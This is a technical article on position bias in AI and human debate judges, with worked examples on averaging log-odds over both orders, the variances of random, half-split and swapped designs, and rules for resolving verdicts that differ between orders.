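Averaging log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. A slot bias of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. For the judge with d = 1, the odds on X are about 20 to 1 in the first slot and 0.37 to 1 in the second. The square root of their product is 2.7, so the geometric mean is 2.7 to 1, which is the odds without the slot bias.

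Cai and colleagues apply the 1977 model with a separate b for each judge, and their analysis shows that a slot bias can sometimes be measured without reading any pair twice. Suppose the inquiry has a third possible origin for the fire, the engine shed. The judge reads the boiler room against the loft, the loft against the engine shed, and the engine shed against the boiler room, with the answer named first in the first slot each time. If each answer has a fixed strength, the three differences in strength cancel around the loop:

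(boiler − loft + b) + (loft − shed + b) + (shed − boiler + b) = 3b

The slot bias is a third of the total. This calculation assumes that each answer has a fixed strength, which is a weakness for debate because an answer's strength can depend on its opponent. For example, the hoist shaft is a good argument against the boiler room but might be worthless against the engine shed. Reading the same speeches in both orders avoids that assumption.

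Experimental psychologists have studied the same problem in perception. In a two-alternative forced-choice experiment, an observer compares two stimuli, often presented one after the other, and says which is longer, brighter or louder. Many observers favour one of the two intervals in which the stimuli appear. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) reanalysed published data and found that these order effects were strong and common.

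Psychologists plot how often an observer judges a stimulus to be the stronger of two as its actual strength varies, with one curve for each order. According to *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, a bias in the observer's decision shifts the two curves in opposite directions from a common position, as in the additive model. Ulrich and Vorberg proposed in 2009 fitting the two curves separately, because a single curve fitted to the pooled data can badly distort the estimate of how small a difference the observer can detect. Averaging a debate judge's results over both orders causes the same kind of distortion, making the judge seem less sensitive than it is.

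Ulrich and Vorberg also required the average of the two curves to equal one half when the two stimuli have the same magnitude. Ulrich later called this a "tautology". He was right for identical stimuli. If X and Y are the same answer, the balanced score satisfies m(X, X) + m(X, X) = 1, so m(X, X) must be one half.

Two stimuli can be equal in the quality being judged and still differ in other ways. *Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks* (2011) gives the example of a vertical and a horizontal line of equal length. In data that Armstrong and Marks published in 1997, observers called the vertical line longer 88% to 96% of the time, even though each line came first equally often. Balancing the order cancelled the order bias but not the illusion. Similarly, content bias can keep the scores of two equally well-supported answers away from 50%, even when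 averaged over both orders.

### Conditions for recovering the unbiased verdict

Averaging a debate judge's log-odds across the two orders cancels the slot bias if four conditions hold. The slot must shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, the speeches must be the same in both orders, the judge must still respond to their content, and the bias must be additive on the scale the experimenter averages. Each of these conditions can fail in practice.

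The shift can differ from question to question, because each question's own b cancels in the average. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which asked a model to compare pairs of statements in both orders, found a lean towards the second statement in one political science study and almost none on average in another. The bias cancels fully only if the slot helps both answers to a given question equally. Otherwise, half of the difference stays in the average.

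Two readings of one debate can't show whether this condition holds, because any two numbers can be written as d + b and d − b. Log-odds of 3 and −1 fit a judge with d = 1 and b = 2, but they fit equally well a judge who is undecided on the content and adds 3 for X when X is in the first slot but only 1 for Y when Y is. Testing the additive model requires more orders or more questions.

In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested averaging over more than two orders. They had eleven language models choose from lists of 20 options, such as the possible purposes of a message to a bank. They rotated each list so that every option occupied every position once, and averaged the logarithms of the probabilities. If each position added a constant to an option's log probability, reversing the original list could not change any answer after averaging. Reversal changed about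 33% of answers on both tasks before averaging, and still changed 14% on one and 18% on the other afterwards. A constant for each position therefore accounts for much of the effect of position, but not all of it.

On a third task, which had only two options, averaging reduced the share of changed answers from 18% to zero. The result had to be zero, because two options have only two orders, and a method that uses both must give the same answer whichever comes first. The models' average accuracy on this task rose only from 72.0% to 73.3%, and of the seven models whose accuracy changed, only three improved. By contrast, all eleven models became more accurate on the 20-option tasks, by an average of 7 points on one and 6 on the other.

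Evidence from many questions also supports the additive model as an approximation. In the OSCAR study, giving each judge a constant slot effect reduced the error in predicting its verdicts on new questions by 14% to 23%, depending on the dataset. But a constant can improve predictions without being exactly right. In perception, the effect of order is not always a constant shift. *Does time ever fly or slow down?*, an analysis of experiments on judging durations, describes cases in which the curves for the two orders differ in shape as well as position.

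If the second reading is of a rerun of the debate, d changes between readings. The average may still summarize the evidence for each answer well, but it isn't an unbiased verdict on either debate.

If a judge always picks the first slot, the experimenter can't tell from its hard verdicts whether it responds to content. Suppose b = 6. If d = 1, the judge gives the first slot a probability of 99.91% when X is there and 99.33% when Y is there. Both verdicts go to the first slot, but the averaged log-odds are still 1, so the experimenter can recover the preference for X from the probabilities. If the judge ignores content (d = 0), it gives the first slot 99.75% both times, and the averaged log-odds are 0. For the DeepSeek judge that nearly always picked the first response, the OSCAR fit estimated a sensitivity of zero even after allowing for the judge's slot bias.

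Telling the two cases apart requires very precise probabilities. Rounded to whole percentages, the judge with a real preference reports 100% and 99%, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. Biases this large do occur. Khan and colleagues reported that GPT-4-Turbo was less confident on average in debates where a swap reversed its verdict, but that in 25% of cases it remained over 98% confident while changing its answer. They had expected it to be close to undecided in such debates. On the additive model, remaining that confident through a reversal requires a slot bias of at least 3.9. The average log-odds is then a small difference between two large numbers, so a slight error in either probability can change the result. Averaging the probabilities themselves is less fragile, but it shrinks the measured preference.

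Even when averaging the two orders cancels the position bias perfectly, the judge's other faults remain. If a judge is overconfident and its log-odds are all twice what they should be, their average will also be twice what it should be. Zhang and colleagues measured this on one of the 20-option tasks in their AnyJev report. Averaging over positions and correcting for favoured labels reduced the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy only from 0.251 to 0.223. Rescaling the log-odds by a single factor, fitted to questions with known answers, reduced it to 0.088.

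### Averaging accuracy or combining judgements

An experimenter who reports that "both orders were averaged" may have marked each verdict right or wrong and averaged the marks, or may have combined the two readings of each debate into a single judgement and marked that. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose a judge with b = 2 reads 100 questions in both orders, each time picking the answer it considers more probable. Its content preference favours the true answer by 1 in log-odds on 70 questions and the false answer by 1 on the other 30. When the true answer comes first, its log-odds are 3 or 1, so the judge always picks it. When the true answer comes second, its log-odds are −1 or −3, so the judge always picks the false one.

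| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One reading of each debate, in random order | 50% on average |
| Both orders, each verdict marked separately | 50% |
| Both orders, with a coin toss to settle split verdicts | 50% on average |
| Both orders, with the log-odds averaged before choosing | 70% |

Marking the two verdicts separately can't improve on random order, because each question contributes one right verdict and one wrong one. Settling split verdicts by coin toss doesn't help either, because the verdicts split on every question and a coin toss is right half the time. Averaging the log-odds gives +1 on 70 questions and −1 on 30, so the judge's preference for the true answer affects the result, which is right 70% of the time. Averaging the probabilities would also give 70%, because shrinkage never moves the result across one half.

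The extra information is how strongly the judge leans in each order, which hard verdicts omit. Similarly, a football team that wins 3–0 at home and loses 2–1 away has one win and one defeat, but it leads 4–2 on total goals.

Combining the readings can only change the result where the two orders disagree. In the additive model, that happens when the slot bias is larger than the judge's preference between the answers. Let r be the share of debates with split verdicts, and let α be the accuracy of the combined judgement on those debates. A random order is right on half of the split debates, so combining improves accuracy by

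r × (α − ½)

In the 70/30 example, r is 1 and α is 0.7, which gives the full 20 points. If only a quarter of the verdicts were split, the gain would be 5 points.

Real gains are usually smaller. Badshah and colleagues compared judging once in a random order with averaging the judge's probabilities from both orders, counting a verdict as correct if it matched the human preference. Averaging was more accurate for all four judges on all three datasets, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The largest increase, from 75.7% to 80.7%, was for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the smallest judge tested. The 32-billion-parameter model from the same family gained only 0.1 points on one dataset. Modest gains make sense if many verdicts are the same in both orders and the rest are mostly close calls, where the judge's own preference is only slightly more accurate than chance.

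The gain can also be negative. If the judge's preference favoured the true answer on 30 of the 100 questions and the false one on 70, combining the log-odds would give an accuracy of 30%, while random order would still give 50%. Combining removes the slot bias, so the result depends on the judge's reading of the arguments, which in this case is worse than chance.

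## Is one random order as good as judging both orders?

Judging each debate once in a random order gives the same accuracy, on average, as judging it in both orders and scoring the two verdicts separately. Random order needs half as many judgements. The choice between the methods depends on how much each one's results vary around that average and how much time or money a second judgement takes.

If a coin toss picks the order, the mill judge still gives the boiler room either 73% or 40%, not the average of the two, so each judgment is as biased as before. Over many debates, the slot bias no longer shifts the average accuracy, but it makes individual judgments vary more.

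Randomizing can therefore cancel the bias on average and still leave every choice dependent on the order. In *Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions* (2026), model judges chose among translations of puns, and the order still influenced their choices after it was randomized. The paper suggests judging in several orders, which costs more.

With a fixed order, more data doesn't help at all. One stage of *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much model judges' verdicts vary, always showed a reference answer first and the candidate second. The paper acknowledges that a position preference would not average out and could shift the win rates. The shift would be as large after a thousand comparisons as after ten. (The detective-story study had a smaller version of this problem, because each story kept one order throughout.)

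### Three designs and their variances

To compare the designs, give each verdict a mark of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and write the mark as a sum:

mark = average accuracy + question effect + s × (b + extra slot effect) + noise

Some debates are easier to judge than others, so the question effect varies between debates, with variance t. The sign s is +1 when the true answer is in the judge's favoured slot and −1 when the false answer is. The average help from the favoured slot is b, now measured in accuracy instead of log-odds. If a judge is right 70% of the time when the true answer is in the favoured slot and 50% of the time when it isn't, average accuracy is 60% and b is 0.10. The extra slot effect, with variance w, reflects that the slot matters more on some questions than on others. The noise, with variance e, is what changes when the judge rereads the same debate in the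 same order.

Under random order, s is +1 or −1 by chance, and its square is always 1, so the slot adds b² + w to the variance of each mark. In a half split, the true answer has the favoured slot in exactly half of the debates, so the b terms add up to zero and only w remains. When the judge reads a debate in both orders, the two marks contain the same slot effects with opposite signs. Averaging the marks removes both b and the extra slot effect, and it halves the variance of the noise. The variance of the measured accuracy is then:

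random order on N questions: (t + b² + w + e)/N

half split on N questions: (t + w + e)/N

both orders on n questions: (t + e/2)/n

A half split therefore has a variance b²/N lower than a coin toss, and it needs no extra judgments. The reduction is largest for a judge that always picks the first slot, for which b is 0.5 and the other terms are zero. Over 100 debates in random order, this judge's measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 points, so a result of 43% or 58% would not be unusual. With a half split, its measured accuracy is always exactly 50%.

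Judging both orders takes two judgements per question, so a fair comparison with a half split sets N = 2n. The variance is then (2t + e)/N for both orders and (t + w + e)/N for the half split. The noise term, e/N, is the same because each design averages N judgements, so judging both orders is better only if w is greater than t. Judging a debate again in the other order cancels the slot effect on that question, but judging a new question instead helps more if questions differ mainly in difficulty.

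### Making a half split work

An experimenter measuring accuracy on a benchmark knows the right answers, so they can easily put the right answer first in exactly half of the debates. To rank debaters, the experimenter would instead put each debater first in half of its debates, which doesn't require knowing the answers. Either way, the experimenter should choose the halves at random, because a list of questions may run from easy to hard or group similar topics together.

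The two orders should also alternate over time. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), another study of model judges' reliability, first showed the same items in both orders on a fixed schedule, and it notes that drift over time could have affected the comparison. For example, if a company updated its model after the judge had read all the debates in one order, the update could look like a slot effect. The study's main experiment used fresh items and showed each in only one order, assigned by a balanced plan fixed in advance, which is close to a half split.

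If the orders come out unequal, the experimenter can correct for it by calculating the accuracy in each order separately and averaging the two. If coin tosses put the true answer first in 120 debates and second in 100, for example, this average has less than 1% more variance than an even split would give. Cai and colleagues tested a more elaborate correction, which estimates each judge's slot bias, by adding artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time, whatever it was. As the orders became more unequal, their method stayed stable while methods that ignored order got worse.

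*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) works out similar variances for a panel of judges. Some judges mark more generously than others, so a model's score depends on which judges it gets. The paper considers picking a judge at random for each response, using a rota that gives every judge equal use, and having all the judges mark the same response. The rota corresponds to the half split, and having all the judges mark the same response is like having one judge read the same debate in both orders.

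With five judges and five judgements per question on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the rota cut the variance of the scores by about 27% to 40% compared with random choice. Zhu and colleagues also found that the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 33% of repetitions with random choice, 27% with all five judges on the same response, and 20% with the rota. Some judges gave much higher scores than others, so there was a lot of variance to remove. Splitting the orders evenly usually removes less. For the judge with an accuracy of 60% and a b of 0.10, it removes 0.01 from a total variance of 0.24, or about 4%.

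### What a second reading costs

Counting only judgements leaves out the work of generating the debates. Let g be the work of generating a debate and j the work of judging it once. A half split takes g + j per question. A presentation swap takes g + 2j, because the judge reads the same speeches twice, and a rerun takes 2g + 2j.

Suppose t = 0.10, w = 0.08, e = 0.05 and b = 0.10, and the budget is 2,200. Then t + w + e + b² = 0.24, the variance of a right-or-wrong mark at 60% accuracy. The table shows how many questions each design can cover within that budget and the standard error of the measured accuracy, in percentage points.

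| Design | Questions if g = 9, j = 1 | Standard error | Questions if g = 1, j = 9 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 220 | 3.3 | 220 | 3.3 |
| Half split | 220 | 3.2 | 220 | 3.2 |
| Presentation swap | 200 | 2.5 | 115 | 3.3 |
| Rerun | 110 | 3.4 | 110 | 3.4 |

The presentation swap is clearly best when a debate uses much more of the budget than a judgement. The second reading means the budget covers only 20 fewer questions, and it removes almost half of the variance per question. A half split would need 368 questions and a budget of 3,680 to do as well. When a judgement uses more of the budget than a debate, the two designs are nearly equal. With these variances, the presentation swap is better as long as one judgement uses less than about five times as much of the budget as one debate.

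Model judges are usually far below that limit. In the main experiments that Kenton and colleagues ran in 2024, each debater wrote four versions of every speech and a model chose the most persuasive. Three rounds therefore took 30 calls to a model (24 drafts and 6 selections), and the verdict took one more. A second reading by the judge would have raised the total per question only from 31 to 32, while generating the debate again would have doubled it. The calls don't all take the same amount of compute, though, because the judge has to read the whole transcript.

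One random order can be the better choice when the judges are human, because each judgement is slow and expensive. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements, which took over a thousand hours at $35 an hour, or at least nine minutes and five dollars per judgement.

The formula for the rerun simplifies by treating the second debate as if it had the same speeches as the first, although the debaters write new ones. Some of t comes from luck in the speeches, such as whether the loft's debater notices the hoist shaft, and two debates average out some of that luck. If this luck accounts for 0.04 of the 0.10, the rerun's standard error falls from 3.4 to 3.1 points, slightly better than the half split. But new speeches can also change how much the slot matters. The slot effects in the two debates then cancel less completely, which raises the standard error.

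This assumes that the experimenter can always find more questions. If a benchmark has only 128 questions and the budget allows judging each one twice, there are no new questions to judge instead, so judging both orders gives a lower variance than judging one.

### Estimating the variances from a pilot

An experimenter rarely knows t and w in advance, but a small pilot in both orders gives enough information to choose a design. Let p be the judge's accuracy over both orders and r the share of debates with split verdicts. When the verdicts split, one is right and the other wrong, so the average mark is one half. Otherwise it is 0 or 1. The variance of the average mark is then

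p(1 − p) − r/4

which equals t + e/2 in the earlier notation. In the budget example, p is 0.60 and r works out at 0.46, which gives 0.24 − 0.115, or 0.125.

With equal numbers of judgements, judging both orders beats using one random order only if r is greater than 2p(1 − p), the rate at which the marks would differ if the two verdicts came from unrelated debates. At 60% accuracy, this threshold is 48%. Beating a half split as well requires r to exceed 2p(1 − p) + 2b², which is 50% for the judge in the example. The two marks for a debate would differ this often only if the slot effect were very strong.

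*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports split verdicts for four judges, at rates from 24% to 53%. At 60% accuracy, at least one of these judges would fall well short of the threshold. For most judges, then, the reason to read both orders is that the second reading costs little or that there are no new questions left to debate. If only 24% of verdicts split in the budget example, the presentation swap's standard error with g = 9 and j = 1 would be 3.0 points instead of 2.5. That is still below the half split's 3.2, but the advantage would disappear once a judgement cost more than about two-fifths as much as a debate.

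Some split verdicts come from noise rather than the order. To find out how many, the experimenter can repeat some readings in the same order. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) did this with a model that judged whether the research hypotheses in each of 180 pairs were equivalent. Repeating the question in the same order changed no decisions, and reversing the order changed five, or 3%. This judge had almost no noise and only a small slot effect, so judging both orders would have helped very little.

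Other judges are much noisier. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked judges to compare the same answers repeatedly, using several wordings of the instructions and both orders. For two of the four judges in one test, a Qwen model and GPT-OSS, random variation between identical calls made up 76% and 88% of the disagreement. For Gemma-3-27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, order was the largest source of disagreement. A second reading in the same order would help a noisy judge nearly as much as one in reverse, but reversing the speeches costs no more, so there is little reason not to do it.

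The noise also depends on the judge's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut another Qwen judge's call-to-call variation from 0.354 to 0.006, but raised its sensitivity to the wording of the instructions almost fivefold. An experimenter who changes the temperature after the pilot should therefore estimate the variances again.

### Kenton and colleagues' comparison of one order with two

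In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared judging one random order with judging both orders on nine tasks of 128 questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics and questions about images. Also judging the second order made no significant difference to average accuracy, but it slightly reduced the variance. They concluded that randomizing the answer's position was enough.

The formulas predict this result because one random order and both orders have the same expected accuracy, so any difference between them is due to chance. With the variances from the budget example, and assuming the single reading is one of the pair, the two averages would typically differ by about 3 points on one task and 1 point across all nine. A test of average accuracy would almost certainly have given this result even with a strongly biased judge.

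On 128 questions, judging both orders would reduce the example judge's standard error to 3.1 points, from 4.3 with one random order. Kenton and colleagues called the reduction they saw minor, which suggests that their judges depended less on the order than the example judge does, or that the new speeches in the second debate added variation.

They also recorded which slot the judges chose, counting 1 for the first answer and 2 for the second. The true answer was equally often in each slot, so an unbiased judge should average 1.5. Many judges' averages differed from 1.5, and the differences were larger in debates than under the other methods of questioning an AI system. Using both orders reduced the variance of these averages but didn't change the averages themselves, because a judge that picks the first slot 60% of the time will keep doing so whichever answers the experimenter puts there.

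Khan and colleagues instead advise judging every transcript in both orders, which makes more sense given that their single-order runs always put the true answer first. If b is 0.10, such a run measures a judge with 60% accuracy at 70% or 50%, depending on which slot the judge favours, and adding the other order corrects that 10-point error. Kenton's team had already removed this error by randomizing the order.

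Khan's presentation swaps also take fewer calls than Kenton's reruns. Leaving aside the effect of new speeches, a rerun beats a half split with the same number of calls only if w is greater than t, so the advice to randomize makes good sense for reruns. It is less convincing for presentation swaps, where the second verdict might take one more call on top of 31.

Although they recommended randomizing, Kenton and colleagues judged most of their experiments in both orders. They then averaged the two results for each question before calculating confidence intervals. Without that step, the intervals can be too narrow or too wide. A judge with no slot bias and no noise is either right in both orders or wrong in both, so 256 verdicts on 128 questions contain no more information than 128 verdicts. Treating them as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.4. If the judge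 always picks the first slot, exactly 128 of the 256 verdicts are right every time, so the true standard error is zero, but the usual formula gives 3.1 points.

### Comparing groups of debates

The stronger slot bias in debates can distort a comparison between debate and another protocol, even if the experimenter randomizes the order. In the earlier example of debaters who speak in turn, a slot bias of 0.7 in log-odds lowered the judge's accuracy from 73% to 71%. If the judge has that bias in debates and none in the other protocol, the judge will be two points less accurate with debate, even if the arguments are just as informative. Asking more questions would measure this gap more precisely but wouldn't remove it. Judging both orders and marking each verdict separately would give the same gap, but combining the judge's confidences from the two orders before marking the answer could remove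 it.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, analyse a related problem in which judges read a whole batch of research proposals in one prompt, in shuffled order, and accept or reject each one. Averaging the decisions over many shuffles identifies the best proposal if it is far enough ahead of the others. But the averages can be misleading when comparing the quality of two groups of proposals, and collecting more decisions doesn't remove the error. Context shifts the log-odds of acceptance, and a given shift changes the probability most when it is near 50%, so the effect doesn't cancel when the groups differ. Li and Ding recommend keeping the random shuffle but estimating quality with a statistical model that includes the judge's earlier decisions.

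### Later tests of random and balanced orders

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, compared random and balanced orders using the same number of judgments for each. Six models scored single texts by choosing from a list of scores with descriptions, and the researchers varied the order of the list. Each model judged every text ten times, using either ten balanced orders, ten random orders or the same order throughout. The researchers measured how closely the average scores followed human ratings of stories and summaries.

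Balanced and random orders were statistically indistinguishable in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Balanced orders beat the single fixed order in 8 of the 12 and never did detectably worse. Averaging ten random orders already removes most of the slot variance for each text, so exact balance can add little. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement. Still, changing only the order of the list changed which response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts.

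*Ideation Arena* (2026), in which judges compare research ideas, shows a similar contrast. Eleven model judges each made 500 comparisons in the original order and again with the order reversed. The two orders ranked the judges by accuracy in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.94. Yet GPT-4o reached the same verdict in both orders only 45% of the time, and the other ten judges did so between 71% and 93% of the time. One order may be enough to rank judges by accuracy, even when many of their verdicts would change in the other order.

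With six answers instead of two, there are 720 possible orders, and experimenters usually try only the rotations of one list. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) shows that averaging over rotations can leave part of the order effect in place. Suppose the mill judge is comparing three places where the fire might have started. The boiler room gains from coming before the loft, the loft from coming before the engine shed, and the engine shed from coming before the boiler room. Two of these three advantages apply in the order boiler room, loft, engine shed, and in every rotation of it. Only one applies when the list is reversed, so the rotations alone don't balance the advantages.

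Yuan and Yuan compared sets of six orders on multiple-choice questions with six options. Averaging Qwen3.8-27B's answers over six random orders left about 16.6% of the variance due to order, and rotation left 13.5%. A better-balanced set, in which every option also appears next to every other option equally often and each order has its reverse, left 5.2%. Across seven models, however, accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points higher with the balanced set than with rotation. Their proof helps explain the small gain, because it shows that no selection of orders can correct a model that still prefers a wrong answer when averaged over all possible orders.

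### Assigning orders to human judges

People remember a debate they have judged, so its two orders have to go to different judges, and the experimenter has to keep differences between those judges from being mistaken for an effect of order. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the mill debate and a debate about a sunken ferry. If Ana reads both with the true answer first and Ben reads both with it second, a difference in their accuracy could come from the order or from Ana being the better judge. Instead, Ana should read the mill debate with the true answer first and the ferry debate with it second, and Ben should do the reverse. Each order is then tested on both debates and with both judges.

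Medical researchers use a similar layout in crossover trials, where every patient takes both treatments and half take them in the opposite order. A patient may still feel the effects of the first treatment while taking the second, which researchers call carryover. Judges who decide several cases in a row can have the same problem. In Li and Ding's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came just after a rejection and 66.6% of those just after an acceptance.

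A model can avoid carryover from one debate to the next by judging each in a new conversation, but a person can't. To counter carryover in people, an experimenter could order the debates using a Williams square, a set of sequences in which every item appears equally often in each position and equally often right after each of the others. Li and Ding found that when proposals are close in quality, a Williams square can make choosing the best one more reliable than random shuffling does, without extra work.

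Khan and colleagues relied more on chance. In their main test, 21 people judged 47 questions. They used a balanced plan to assign each person a protocol for each question, but randomized the sequence of questions and the order of the answers. With 953 judgements in all, the number made in each order would typically differ by only about 3% of the total. Even with a b of 0.10, that would shift the average by only about 0.3 points. Human judges also showed little slot bias when they read debates.

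Exact balance for each person can also give judges a clue to the right answer. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer that may be true or false. Khan and colleagues didn't fix the number of correct consultants per person, because if exactly half were right, someone who had agreed with the first several might start to disagree with the rest. The order of answers carries a similar risk if judges know that the true answer comes first exactly half of the time. An experimenter can avoid this risk by balancing the orders across the whole group and letting each person's share vary.

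Questions may also be scarcer for people than for models. Khan and colleagues used at most one question per story, which left them with 200 usable questions for all their human experiments. Several people judged each question under each protocol, and splitting them evenly between the two orders requires no extra judgments. With four people per question and the variances from the budget example, an even split gives a variance of 0.1125 per question, compared with 0.135 if a coin toss decides the order for each person.

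## What should be done when the two orders give different verdicts?

In the mill fire debate, the judge favored the boiler room with 73% confidence in one order and the loft with 60% in the other, but the insurer needs one result. The experimenter can average the judge's confidences, call a tie, toss a coin, ask another judge or discard the debate. This choice can change the reported accuracy more than the slot bias does.

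### Five rules applied to the same verdicts

Suppose a judge with a slot bias of 0.7 in log-odds reads 100 debates in both orders. In 60 debates it prefers one answer by 2.0, the true answer in 54 and the false one in 6. In the other 40, which are close, it prefers one answer by only 0.3, the true answer in 22 and the false one in 18. The slot bias outweighs a preference of 0.3 but not one of 2.0, so the two orders give different verdicts in all 40 close debates and in none of the others.

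| Rule | What goes in | What comes out | Accuracy in the example | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the confidences | Two probabilities | A probability and a winner | 76% | Relies on confidences that may mean little |
| Call a tie | Two verdicts | A winner or a tie | 74%, with half a mark per tie | Hides how sure the judge was each time |
| Toss a coin | Two verdicts and a coin | A winner | 74% on average | Adds noise and hides the split |
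| Ask another judge | Two verdicts and a further opinion | A winner | 78%, if the other judge is right on 60% of the close questions | Brings in the other judge's biases |
| Discard the debate | Two verdicts | A winner or nothing | 90%, on 60 questions | Removes the close questions |

Only averaging uses the strength of the judge's leaning, whether the experimenter averages probabilities or log-odds. It works best if a judge that reverses its verdict is also unsure of it. In actual debates, this was only partly true of GPT-4-Turbo, which Khan and colleagues found to be over 98% confident both times in 25% of cases. (They wrote "25% of the total cases", which probably means the cases with a reversed verdict.)

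For a debate like that, the average of the two probabilities must lie between 49% and 51%, so the winner depends on tiny differences in the judge's confidence. Judging each debate once and accepting only verdicts above 98% would not prevent errors either, because all of these debates would pass and, with a random order, about half of the verdicts would be wrong.

Scoring the disagreement as a tie worth half a mark gives the same expected accuracy as tossing a coin, with less noise. A coin toss is therefore useful only when someone has to act on one answer, and the insurer would want to know that the answer was chosen that way.

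### Asking again, or asking someone else

Asking the same judge for more votes helps only if the split came from noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's votes went against its own majority. Matching the 50-vote majority with 95% probability took 11 votes, and 15 on the least stable questions.

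The order was randomized for each vote, so some of this variation may have come from position bias. That bias can also decide the majority. If a judge always picks the answer shown first and votes 11 times, one answer must be shown first at least six times, and that answer wins. An even number of votes, half in each order, would correctly give a tie.

A different judge can add new information, but it should also read the debate in both orders, or its own slot bias may decide the verdict. In Feng and colleagues' 2025 tests on written answers, panels of models improved consistency by up to 15%. People gave inconsistent verdicts on about a third of the harder pairs in the same study, so a human judge won't always resolve the disagreement.

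Calling in another judge only for split verdicts also makes judges harder to compare. In the example, the second judge decided 40 of the 100 questions, so the 78% applies to the two judges together, not to the first alone. If one protocol produces more splits than another, the second judge will have more influence on its results.

### Letting the judge declare a tie

The experimenter can also let the judge declare a tie, instead of imposing one afterwards. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* tested this with four judges and two prompt layouts. In six of the eight combinations, the two orders disagreed more often when a tie was available, even though a judge that couldn't separate two answers no longer had to choose a slot.

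When ties were allowed, the judges often called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. With the article printed before the summaries, GPT-5-mini picked the same slot in both orders on 27.1% of pairs when it had to choose a winner. Allowing ties lowered this to 12.8%, but the judge called a tie in exactly one order on another 26.4%, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%.

Disagreement between the two orders was lower when the judge assessed each summary separately before comparing them on four criteria, and was allowed to declare a tie. It was 44% to 65% lower than when the judge compared them on the same criteria without either change. However, the judges picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and declared a tie in both orders in 51% to 67%. For debates with one true answer, a judge that nearly always declares a tie would be consistent but of little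 use to the insurer.

### What remains after discarding the splits

Discarding split verdicts raised the accuracy in the example from 74% to 90%, although the judge had not improved. The 40 discarded questions were harder for the judge than the 60 that remained. It had only a slight preference on them and was barely better than chance.

Discarding split verdicts can raise accuracy even if every question is equally hard. Suppose a judge with no slot bias picks the better answer 80% of the time, independently in each reading. It is right twice on 64% of debates, wrong twice on 4%, and split on the other 32%. Without the splits, its accuracy is 64 out of 68, or 94%. Two independent verdicts that agree are better evidence than one, but the 94% applies only to the debates on which they agree.

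An experimenter who discards splits should therefore report the share of debates that remain, along with the accuracy over all of them. Otherwise, a judge that splits on most debates could seem better than one that settles nearly all of them. The same problem affects a comparison of two debate protocols if they produce different numbers of splits, because each would keep a different set of questions. (If the judge's strongest preferences tend to be for false answers, discarding splits lowers the accuracy instead.)

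Keeping only the verdicts that agree in both orders can also make a judge look more coherent than it is. In the study of summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 read the article first and split on 53% of pairs. Out of 800 sets of three summaries of the same article, only 117 had the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. None of those 117 contained a contradiction such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

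### How often verdicts split

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of model judges, measured how often several judges kept their verdicts when the answers were swapped, and found that most favoured whichever answer came first.

In more recent studies, the share of pairs that get different verdicts in the two orders varies widely. In the November 2026 study of summaries, which tested four judges on 1,200 swapped pairs each and allowed no ties, it ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Feng and colleagues found rates of 25% to 76% for three models in December 2025, but they included pairs on which the judge called a tie in only one order, so the two ranges are not strictly comparable.

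Both studies compared written answers, not debates. In a debate, each side points out the other's weaknesses. This could make the better answer easier to recognise, but two persuasive cases could also leave the judge less certain than two plain answers. The rates show that splits are common enough to need a rule, but debate judges may produce them more or less often.

### Telling slot bias from noise

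A split verdict can come from noise as well as from slot bias. The judge with 80% accuracy in either order had no slot bias, but it still split on 32% of pairs. Two checks help separate noise from slot bias.

When the two orders give different verdicts, two checks can help tell position bias from noise. The first is to repeat some readings in the same order and see whether swapping changes the verdict more often than repeating does. The second is to count how often the judge chose the first slot both times and how often it chose the second slot both times. Noise alone produces both kinds of split equally often, each in 16% of all pairs for a judge with 80% accuracy. A judge that favours the first slot produces more first-slot splits.

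The difference between the two shares has a simple meaning. Let F be the share of pairs on which the judge chose the first slot twice, and S the share on which it chose the second slot twice. Verdicts that agree give each slot one win, so they cancel out, and

F − S = how often the first slot wins − how often the second slot wins

The researchers who compared summaries ran both checks. The table shows their results for the setup that printed the summaries before the article and allowed no ties. The identical repeats covered 50 of the 200 articles.

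| Judge | Changed on an identical repeat | Split after a swap | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.9% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 32.7% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 48.6% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 23.7% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

GPT-4o-mini almost never changed its verdict when the order stayed the same, so nearly all its disagreements between the two orders came from the order. GPT-5-mini was less consistent, but it still chose the second slot in both orders almost five times as often as the first.

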